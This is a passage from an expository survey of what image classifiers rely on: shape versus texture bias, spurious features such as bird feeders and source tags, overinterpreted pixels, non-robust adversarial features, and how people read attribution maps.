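BagNets show that small patches are enough to classify most ImageNet pictures, but ordinary networks may use more than that. The best evidence that some ordinary networks rely almost entirely on small patches comes from VGG-16. When Brendel and Bethge rearranged pictures into textures, which people find much harder to recognise, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The test may favour VGG-16 somewhat, because the rearrangement preserves the kind of network statistics that style transfer uses. They also masked several parts of a picture at once. If the parts were more than 30 pixels apart, the combined effect on VGG-16's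 score was close to the sum of the separate effects. In deeper networks such as ResNet-50, the effect of masking one part depended more on whether distant parts were also masked.

### What pushes a network towards texture

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) first tested whether shape is harder for convolutional networks to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images of large letters made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

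The way researchers usually train on ImageNet turned out to matter more. To get more variety from the same pictures, they show the network random crops, some of which cover as little as 8% of a picture. A crop of that size may contain plenty of fur but hardly any outline. When Hermann and colleagues always used the middle of the picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then went back to random crops and added other changes to the training pictures, one on top of another:

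| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + distorted colours | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + stronger changes, longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

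From the first row to the last, shape answers rose by 26.6 percentage points and texture answers fell by 25.1. About half the shift from texture to shape therefore came from the network getting worse at recognising the texture.

The training objective and the architecture had smaller effects. A ResNet-50 trained without labels, using SimCLR, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 40.4% for one trained with labels on images altered in the same way. Replacing convolutions with local attention made little difference, with a shape bias of 20.2% compared with 23.2% for the comparable convolutional network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a shape bias of 20.3%.

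Hermann and colleagues also considered whether ImageNet's many dog breeds caused the texture bias, since breeds with similar shapes may differ mainly in their coats. The breeds can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained without the labels still mostly classified images by texture.

These networks nevertheless encoded shape. A probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 77.9% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 65.6%, although AlexNet's classifications mostly followed the texture. A probe on the corresponding layer of ResNet-50 identified the shape in 66.2% and the texture in 80.9%.

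### Preference and reliance

A cue-conflict image shows which cue a classifier follows when shape and texture indicate different classes. An ordinary photograph of a cat can't show this, because the shape and the fur both indicate "cat".

A classifier that always goes by texture when texture and shape conflict may still be able to recognise a cat by shape alone. Suppose it gives a label 2 points for a matching shape and 3 for a matching texture, then picks the label with the most points. For the cat with an elephant's skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2. The classifier goes by texture in every such conflict, so its shape bias is 0%. But for an ordinary cat with its fur blurred beyond recognition, "cat" gets 2 points and every other label gets none, so the classifier still picks "cat".

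Burgert, Stoll and colleagues make this objection in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) and add three more. The texture pictures also carry colour and pieces of shape, so a boat with a "chair texture" contains recognisable bits of chair. The texture covers the background too, so it fills a larger area than the object. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

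The scoring also has problems, according to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The result also depends on which labels count. If a network's best guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test that ignores "rabbit" will record "cat". When all of ImageNet's labels counted, convolutional networks on average named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. When only a limited set counted, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages would be 16% with all the labels and 40% with the limited set.

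Kim and colleagues propose testing shape and texture with separate pictures and giving credit for near misses. Their sensitivity score is

(1/N) · Σ_i 1/r_i,

where N is the number of pictures and r_i is the rank of the correct label for picture i. If the correct label comes first, second and fourth for three pictures, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 0.58. On this test, the share of a ResNet-50's total sensitivity that came from texture was 0.49, so the network was almost evenly balanced. Its texture preference on the cue-conflict images was 0.77.

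This test has its own weakness. The shape pictures show things like clocks and hourglasses, while the texture pictures show things like strawberries and brain coral. A network might therefore score higher on shape because it is better at recognizing clocks than coral.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by taking information away from ordinary photographs. They used 800 ImageNet pictures in 16 categories and altered each in four ways:

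- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, which are about 75 pixels wide.
- To disrupt local shape as well, they shuffled a 6 by 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide.
- To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges sharp.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to shades of grey.

Twenty people took part, and this time they chose from written names instead of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

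| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
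| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when its pictures had less texture, and almost three quarters when they were cut into 36 pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. With newer training methods, the same design kept more than twice as much of its accuracy in the 36-piece test. The vision transformer did about as well as the retrained ResNet-50, so transformers aren't necessarily better at this. CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

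If the conclusion is right, these networks depend on cues like a dog's eyes, nose and ears. But shuffling breaks up the whole picture, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the face.

This result is also hard to reconcile with BagNets, which classify most ImageNet pictures from patches slightly smaller than the 37-pixel tiles, so the tiles must still have contained a lot of useful information. Either the basic ResNet-50 depended on larger structures, or the seams between the tiles misled it. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling adds block-like edges that could affect a network independently of shape.

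The balance depended on the kind of picture. Burgert and colleagues compared five collections of ordinary photographs, including one of pets, with five medical and five satellite collections, using a ResNet-50 for each. Disrupting shape hurt performance most on ordinary photographs. Removing colour caused a large drop in performance on most of the medical collections, which makes sense for images of stained tissue and skin. Chest X-rays were an exception because they have no colour to remove. Reducing texture hurt performance most on satellite pictures, where categories like fields and housing are patterns more than objects.

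### Whether the damage was equal

Removing shape may hurt a network more than removing texture only because the experimenters removed more of the shape than of the texture. Burgert and colleagues' checks suggest that they did. By their measures, a filter almost identical to the one in the experiment left 52% of the texture in a picture, while shuffling 36 tiles left 18% of the shape.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this by measuring how well the categories remain separated after each alteration. They describe every picture with a fixed set of measurements that don't come from a neural network. Each picture becomes a point z_i, and each category k has an average point μ_k. They then calculate

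J = S_B / S_W, with S_B = Σ_k n_k · ‖μ_k − μ‖² and S_W = Σ_k Σ_i ‖z_i − μ_k‖²,

where n_k is the number of pictures in category k, μ is the average of all the pictures, and the inner sum in S_W covers the pictures in category k. J is large when the categories are far apart and the pictures within each category are close together. The damage done by an alteration is

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original.

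If J is 4 for the original pictures and 1 after blurring, the SDI (Semantic Degradation Index) is 0.75.

Jiang and colleagues reduced texture with an ordinary blur and disrupted shape by warping the image smoothly, without leaving seams. They applied both at many strengths and compared results at similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

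The result may have reversed because of the choice of alterations rather than the calibration. Jiang and colleagues also report one typical setting of each alteration, without matching the damage, and four of the five networks already did worse under blur than under warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under warping. For most of the networks, replacing tile shuffling with warping and the edge-preserving filter with a blur was apparently enough to reverse the result. A blur also softens the edges that define local shape. Blurred pictures kept 79% of the original shape by one of the researchers' measures and 57% by the other.

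The SDI also depends on the chosen measurements, and a network or a person may separate the categories by something those measurements don't capture. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, pictures and measurements they used. In both studies, convolutional networks use shape and texture on ordinary photographs, but the results don't settle which matters more.

They agree more closely on newer networks. The transformers that Jiang and colleagues tested generally kept more accuracy than the convolutional networks under both alterations. Their internal activity also remained a better predictor of brain responses recorded from eight people who had seen the unaltered pictures.

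### The same pieces in two arrangements

For faces, the more useful question is whether a network can use the arrangement of parts at all. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests this with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it recognises both. There are nine categories, so guessing would succeed for one pair in 81.

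The 86 networks' scores ranged from almost zero to nearly as high as people's. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels got 23.6% of the pairs right. SigLIP, a model of the same size trained on pictures and captions, got 77.8%, although the two had similar accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%). DINOv2, trained without labels or captions, also did well. A BagNet scored near chance, so the seams between the pieces did not reveal the answer.

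Training on repainted pictures, which greatly raises shape bias, hardly improved this score. Across all the networks, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64. A network can therefore have a high shape bias because it has stopped using texture, without becoming much better at using arrangement.

Doshi and colleagues also limited which patches could exchange information inside one version of DINOv2. Performance fell sharply when each patch could attend only to patches one or two steps away, especially when they set this limit in the middle layers, but hardly changed when each patch could attend only to more distant ones. This is good evidence that the network used relations between distant parts, as it would have to do to recognise a face by the arrangement of its parts. However, the pictures showed whole objects, and the experiment did not test faces separately.

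### Larger models

Shape bias has generally risen since the first cue-conflict experiment. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) reported that their transformer matched people's preference for shape more closely than any earlier model had.

Vision-language models fall between people and the old convolutional networks in shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found shape biases from 52.9% to 73.8% when models chose from a list. A version of CLIP, which many of these models use to process pictures, had a shape bias of about 60%. Changing the instructions had a limited effect, with one model's shape bias ranging from 49% to 72%. Instructions also had a limited effect on people, who still had a shape bias of about 70% when told to ignore the shape and name the texture.

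Those models are now old. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested much newer ones on seven other conflicts in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*. None of the seven directly opposes shape and texture, but two come close. In one, the researchers combined the coarse, blurry content of one picture with the fine detail of another. In the other, they split each picture mathematically into waves, then combined the strengths of one picture's waves, which carry little information about where anything is, with the positions of another's, which determine where the edges fall.

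| Share of answers that followed | People | Gemma 4 12B | InternVL3.5 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse content, not fine detail | 79.5% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| Wave positions, not wave strengths | 97.4% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| The object, not a word written over it | 67.5% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 88.0% |

The models followed the positions of edges as consistently as people did, so they don't classify by overall statistics alone. But they relied on fine detail more than people did. Part of that difference may come from the size of the pictures on people's screens, because fine detail is harder to see in a small or distant picture. When the researchers told Gemma 4 12B to go by the coarse content, it did so 56.5% of the time, well below the rate for people without that instruction.

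### Robustness and human-like mistakes

Geirhos and colleagues argued that a higher shape bias makes networks more robust, because noise and bad weather disturb texture more than outlines. In one set of tests, their ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures handled most kinds of distortion better than the standard network. But on a broader test of 15 kinds of damage, its average error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network's 76.7. It did better on noise but much worse on several kinds of blur. A network trained on both ordinary and repainted pictures did best, with 69.3, so the gain may have come from more varied training pictures. Burgert and colleagues cite later work suggesting that repainting can improve robustness independently of shape bias.

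Nor does a high shape bias show that a network makes the same mistakes as people. *Error consistency* measures that more directly:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where agreement means that the network and a person are both right or both wrong about a picture. Suppose each gets 80% of the pictures right. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

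*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that a network could get a high shape bias by naming a few shapes correctly and giving nonsense answers for the rest, so its mistakes would be very different from people's. Robustness is no better a sign of human-like vision, since some models now outperform people on certain kinds of damaged pictures. Burgert and colleagues cite evidence that even robust networks tend to make mistakes on different pictures than people do.

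## Predictive features that people do not notice or cannot name

People know about cues such as shape and texture. A classifier can also depend on things that nobody would give as a reason, such as the hand holding a fish, or on patterns too faint for people to see. Researchers mostly agree about cues like the hand, but they disagree about whether the faint patterns are real properties of the objects or by-products of the networks.

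### Fingers, source tags and padding

Brendel and Bethge looked for the small image patches that gave their BagNets the most evidence for a class. For "tench", a large freshwater fish that anglers like to hold up for photographs, these patches often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. For "groom", they showed the place where a suit meets a neck. The fingers are a spurious feature, meaning they predict the label in the data but are not part of the object. Anyone who sees the patch can understand why it helps predict the label, but few people would accept it as a way of recognising a fish.

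Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep neural network with an older kind of program, a Fisher vector classifier, on a standard collection of 9,963 pictures. Both recognised horses well. The deep network's attribution maps highlighted the horse and rider, but some of the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

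The researchers then edited the pictures, which confirmed the suspicion raised by the maps. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older program's "horse" score but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older program's answer from "car" to "horse".

The deep network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the others at the edges, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The network used this blue border as evidence for "aeroplane", and its output changed considerably when the researchers padded the pictures differently. The researchers missed this shortcut when they looked through the maps by hand, and found it only after a program grouped similar maps together.

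### How common spurious features are in ImageNet

The first large survey, *Salient ImageNet* (2021), covered 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and found at least one spurious feature in 93 of them. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi extended it to all 1,000 in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022). For each category, they took the five units in a network's second-to-last layer that best predicted the label. Online workers looked at pictures that strongly activated each unit and judged whether it responded to the object itself, a separate object or the background. Of the 5,000 pairs of category and unit, 630 were spurious by majority vote, and 357 categories had at least one. For example, a unit that responded to mountains was spurious for "marmot" and "ski" but not for "volcano", where the mountain is part of the object.

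These votes show what a unit responds to, but they don't show whether the spurious feature can produce the label by itself. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, tested that with real photographs. They first split the score for category k into parts,

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + constant,

where each α_l follows one of the main ways in which the network's activity varies among training pictures of that category. One part of the "hummingbird" score responded to bird feeders, which are clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird pictures. People checked the most promising parts and identified 322 spurious features in 233 categories. The researchers then collected photographs that showed the feature without the object. Several networks labelled empty bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Some even gave "hummingbird"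 for a feeder with bees on it, although "bee" is also an ImageNet category.

Neuhaus and colleagues built a test with 75 photographs for each of 100 of these features. For the feeder, the test measures the probability that a network gives a photograph of a hummingbird a higher "hummingbird" score than a photograph with only the feeder. A network's result is the average of this probability over the 100 features, and a perfect result is 1.

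| Network | Trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 categories | First trained on a larger ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 0.850 | 0.917 |

The larger ImageNet has about 21,000 categories, including separate labels for things like bird feeders and eucalyptus, which probably explains some of the improvement. Two CLIP-based networks, first trained on about two billion captioned pictures, did no better, with 0.879 and 0.912.

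The problem is less common in ordinary use than these figures suggest, because the test included a photograph only if at least two of four chosen networks had mislabelled it. All four were convolutional, so the test may be harder for convolutional networks than for transformers. That could explain why its results seem to contradict those of Singla and colleagues, who added noise to parts of pictures and found transformers more sensitive to spurious features.

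Neuhaus and colleagues also deleted the spurious parts of the score whenever they were positive. For the network used to find the features, the test result rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by only 0.6 points. The spurious features were therefore seldom needed for a correct label, although they were often sufficient to produce the label. Some of the lost accuracy came from pictures where the labelled object, such as a hockey puck, had been cropped out, so the network had been right even though the object was not visible.

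More recent networks still have the problem. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) reports that for a few ImageNet categories, every network design tested predicts the label from the background nearly every time, even when the object is covered. For "basketball" the background usually contains players and a court, and for "bearskin", a tall fur hat, it contains military uniforms.

### Spurious features in vision-language models

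A model that answers in text could in principle be told to ignore the bird feeder. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, tested whether such models depend on these cues and whether instructions help. A language model listed things that often appear near an object, and an object detector then ranked the pictures by how clearly each of those things was visible. The researchers asked several models whether the object was in the picture, using the pictures at the top and bottom of the ranking. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for 100 ImageNet categories:

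| Model | Object and cue | Object only | Cue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4% | 91.7% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion weights) | 97.0% | 83.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 83.8% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

Qwen3.5, from 2026, depended on the cues at least as much as the older Qwen2-VL. But Hosseini and colleagues warn against comparing models with these figures, because they chose the cue with the largest effect separately for each model and category. The pictures without the cue may also be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual viewpoint. Instructions made little difference, and the gap between pictures with and without the misleading cue remained even when the prompt named that cue.

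*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of spurious cue from mistakes GPT-4o had made on existing tests. The best of 15 models answered only 37.1% of the resulting questions correctly. Because the questions came from one model's failures, the low score is a poor guide to how often models go wrong in general, but it suggests that different models share many of these weaknesses. After further training on artificial examples of such cues, accuracy rose to 78.4%, so at least some of the dependence on these cues comes from the training pictures.

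### Pixels that look meaningless

A bird feeder has a name. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of a picture that is enough for a network's label, without requiring it to make sense to people. Their procedure works backwards from the whole picture:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and record the probability of the network's original label.
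2. Permanently mask the pixel that mattered least.
3. Repeat until few pixels are left.

The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as ships and dogs. Each picture has 1,024 pixels, so keeping the last 5% leaves about 51 scattered dots. ImageNet pictures have far too many pixels for the same method, so for those they used the gradient to choose many pixels at each step, and kept 10%.

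The results for one design, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full pictures | Full pictures | 95.2% |
| Full pictures | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Full pictures | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

Four people who tried to classify 100 of the pictures from the selected 5% of pixels got 19.2% right, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. People get about 94% right on the full pictures. The four had no practice with the reduced pictures, but neither had the network in the second row. On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy when trained and tested on the selected 10% of pixels, compared with 77.5% for full pictures.

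Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a label in pixels that mean nothing to people. They conclude that these pixels contain real statistical patterns, because a new network can learn from them and do well on new pictures.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The first network's answer determined which pixels were kept, so their positions may reveal that answer. If the pixels kept from "ship" pictures tend to lie in different places from those kept from "dog" pictures, a second network could learn the difference and repeat the first network's answers. Random pixels don't have this problem, and the new network reached 51.3% with them. That is far better than guessing, so even 51 pixels carry a good deal of information, but much less than the 95.0% suggests.

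The selected pixels also depended heavily on the network that selected them. Another ResNet18, trained on the same full pictures from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of pictures correctly from these pixels. The search covers so many possible sets of pixels that it may find some to which one particular network responds too strongly.

On ImageNet, some of the selected pixels made more sense. For a pizza they were mostly on the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. A person may be unable to tell what the selected pixels show on their own but still recognise the bamboo in the full image.

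### Non-robust features

The features furthest from human reasons are spread so thinly over a picture that people don't notice when they change. Ilyas and colleagues define them by extending their measure of usefulness, the average of y · f(x). A feature is robustly useful to degree γ if

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0,

where δ stands for any change to the picture within a fixed, very small limit. The feature must still point to the right label after the worst such change. A useful feature that fails this test for every γ is non-robust.

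Suppose a feature multiplies each of the 150,000 numbers in a picture by 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results, and its usefulness is 0.8. If every number, on a scale from 0 to 1, shifts by 0.01 in the harmful direction, the sum falls by 150,000 · 0.001 · 0.01 = 1.5. The feature's usefulness drops to −0.7, so it now points to the wrong label on average, although the picture looks the same. A muzzle detector with a usefulness of 0.6 might lose only 0.1 from a change this small, but ordinary training still gives more weight to the first feature.

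Predictive features that people do not notice offer an explanation for adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes that make a network give the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the changes alter features that predict the label, and tested this with pictures that appear mislabeled. Many people had previously thought of the mistakes as glitches.

They gave each training picture a new label and changed its pixels very slightly, until an ordinary network agreed with the new label. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on nothing but these pictures, then tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels:

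| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet with fewer, broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. Under a fixed rule, every dog might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned from what people can see would call ordinary dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The new network got 43.7% right, while guessing would get 10%. It must have learned from the tiny changes, and the features it learned must also be present in ordinary pictures of cats.

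So non-robust features are enough to classify many pictures, and the first network used them, since changing them changed its answers. The experiment doesn't measure how much an ordinary network needs them when the muzzle and fur are also visible.

### Real patterns, bugs or artefacts

Several researchers accept the result but doubt that non-robust features are properties of cats in the way that ears are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) points out that Ilyas and colleagues extracted the features with networks trained on labels. If the features are as useful as ordinary ones, a network should also be able to learn a good general description of pictures from them alone. The paper concludes that the features are not good enough for this.

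*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are closer to the features people use than they seem. A non-robust feature might respond to a small but highly predictive piece of something people recognise in an animal's face, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A tiny change to the image could then disturb the feature without visibly changing the nose.

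Other adversarial examples may involve no useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention such examples, from which a new network cannot learn to classify ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Some adversarial examples could therefore come from useful features and others from bugs.

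The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, thinks that a non-robust feature could be an artefact rather than real signal or meaningless noise. An artefact is something that the method of observation adds to the data, such as a lens flare in a photograph. The flare can help to predict where the sun was, although there was no bright streak in the landscape. A non-robust feature could similarly help a network predict "cat" although it depends as much on how the network processes pictures as on cats.

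Buckner warns against assuming that everything people can't see is an artefact. Some birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Those contrasts are real and matter for mating. Evolution shaped people's sense of which features are natural by favouring what was useful to their ancestors, so other features could predict just as well.

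To tell the two apart, Buckner recommends classifying the features, tracing what in a network's design produces them, checking whether very different methods find the same ones, and intervening on them. He illustrates intervention with the visual migraines he had while living in Germany. Sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest caused them, and he had them nowhere else there. The migraine's shimmering pattern predicted the forest perfectly, but treating the migraine would not have changed the trees.

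The pixel subsets of Carter and colleagues look more like artefacts by the second of these tests, because another network of the same design mostly failed to recognise them. Non-robust features do better, since Ilyas and colleagues found that changes made to fool one network often fool others, and more often when the other network's design had also learned well from the seemingly mislabelled pictures. But all of these were neural networks with similar training, so they could share an artefact.

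### Whether people can guess the network's label

Firestone points out that people often choose the network's label for a strange pattern, which suggests that its features are less alien than they appear. In Zhou and Firestone (2019), *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 200 people looked at 48 odd patterns that AlexNet had labelled as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Given AlexNet's label and a random one from the other patterns, they chose AlexNet's 74% of the time. When all 48 labels were available, 88% of people matched AlexNet more often than chance would predict. When the question was simply "What is this?", 90% did. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a better guide to networks' mistakes than most people had assumed.

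Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. With 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average, so a person with two matches out of 48 counted as above chance. The average person matched AlexNet on about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% for guessing. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on half or more.

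Dujmović and colleagues then replaced the random alternative labels with more plausible ones. For a glowing orange curve labelled "volcano", people chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which might involve such a curve. Across ten patterns, agreement was 28.5%, compared with 49.8% with random alternatives and 25% expected from guessing.

The experimenters picked those alternatives by eye to be difficult, so 28.5% isn't a typical figure either. When Zhou and Firestone used AlexNet's own second choice as the alternative ("pretzel" instead of "bagel"), people still preferred its first choice 62% of the time. Together, the experiments suggest that people notice the colours and rough shapes behind many of the labels. These cues narrow down the possibilities but are seldom enough for people to single out one label, whereas the network does so with more than 99%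 confidence.

Most of these patterns had visible shapes and colours, so they are weak evidence about non-robust features in ordinary photographs. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They found that subtle changes designed to mislead networks also influence how people perceive a picture.

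### What an explanation in words could say

Plain words can accurately explain a network's reliance on a spurious feature like the bird feeder. "The network answered 'hummingbird' because of the feeder" is true of the network, even though the feeder is a bad reason. This explanation is hard to find because nobody thinks to check the feeder.

Non-robust features are a bigger problem. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on them, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Carter and colleagues likewise argue that a faithful method should show their dots, and that a method designed to produce sensible-looking maps may mislead people into trusting the network. A bright patch on the basset's face could come from the muzzle or from a faint pattern in the pixels there, and the map would look the same.

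How much a verbal explanation leaves out depends on which account of the features is correct. If many of them are small pieces of noses and whiskers, "because of the nose" is a rough but fair explanation. If they are real patterns that people can't see, we can only describe where they are and what happens when they change. If they are artefacts or bugs, the explanation has to be about the network's design or weights, and any explanation about dogs would be misleading.

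Ilyas and colleagues propose changing the networks instead, by building human preferences into their training. One way is to train a network on pictures altered to fool it, so that it learns to ignore changes too small for people to see. A 2024 forum post, *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, describes an experiment in which Guy Gaziv and colleagues trained a network this way, then looked for somewhat larger changes that still altered its answers. Those changes also altered the answers of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size did not.

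A network like that depends more on things people can see, but not necessarily on the object. Singla and colleagues found that this training made ResNets more sensitive to spurious features, and Neuhaus and colleagues discovered the bird feeder feature in a network trained the same way.

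## How people read their own reasons into attribution maps

An attribution map marks places in a picture, and the viewer has to supply the reason. Someone who recognises a basset by its face will probably take a bright patch there as a sign that the network does too, although the fur on the face could produce the same patch. This is belief projection, the assumption that a model classifies a picture for the same reasons you would. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) turned it into a formula that predicts what people will conclude from a given map.

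### Comparing the map with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto start from the idea that people treat an unfamiliar network like an unfamiliar person, and expect it to give the answer they would give. When they see a map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn themselves for each possible label. For a picture x and a map e, the viewer's belief that the network chose label c is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) / Σ_c′ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x).

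P(c | x) is the viewer's belief before seeing the map. The other term, the likelihood, measures how well the map fits the one the viewer would have drawn for c:

p(e | c, x) = λ · exp(−λ · (1 − s)).

Here s is the similarity of the two maps, from 0 if they don't overlap to 1 if they highlight the same places in the same proportions. The constant λ, the only number the researchers fitted to their data, sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps diverge.

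Suppose a viewer sees a photograph of a wolfish dog, and gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 and "wolf" 0.2. The map turns out to be bright on the animal's long legs. It fits the viewer's idea of "dog" with a likelihood of 0.2 and of "wolf" with 0.9. (With λ = 2, these values correspond to similarities of about 0.2 and 0.95, leaving out the λ in front, which cancels.) The belief in "dog" becomes

0.8 · 0.2 / (0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.9) = 0.16 / 0.34 = 0.47.

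The viewer was fairly sure of "dog" and now slightly favours "wolf".

The researchers tested the formula with 89 photographs, 30 that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly and 59 that it had misclassified. Participants guessed whether the network had chosen the correct label or a plausible wrong one. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another group of 46 also saw attribution maps. Other people drew around the regions that mattered for each label, and the researchers used the average of these drawings to approximate the map a viewer would have drawn.

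Without maps, people guessed that the network was right 73% of the time, but it was right on only 34% of the photographs. Their guess was understandable, since a ResNet-50 gets about three quarters of ordinary ImageNet pictures right and the researchers had deliberately included many mistakes. Maps raised the share of correct guesses by about 14 percentage points on photographs the network got wrong, and lowered it by about 3 points on those the network got right. People guessed less accurately with the map than without it on 33 of the 89 photographs.

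The formula's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's guesses. Much of that probably comes from the initial beliefs, which the researchers had measured and put into the formula. But a version with only those beliefs did significantly worse, so people do seem to rely partly on comparing the map with their own. The drawings were a rough measure of people's own maps, though. For the correct label, people had to enclose the object, while for the wrong label they had to enclose what they believed "the robot" had attended to.

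### Expecting the network to find the same pictures easy

An earlier experiment with 631 participants gives better evidence that people project their own judgement. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) also asked people to guess a ResNet-50's answers. Bayesian teaching means choosing explanations by how far they would move a simulated learner towards the network's actual answer. Some participants saw example pictures chosen this way, some saw attribution maps (made by a method equivalent to RISE), some saw both, and some saw neither.

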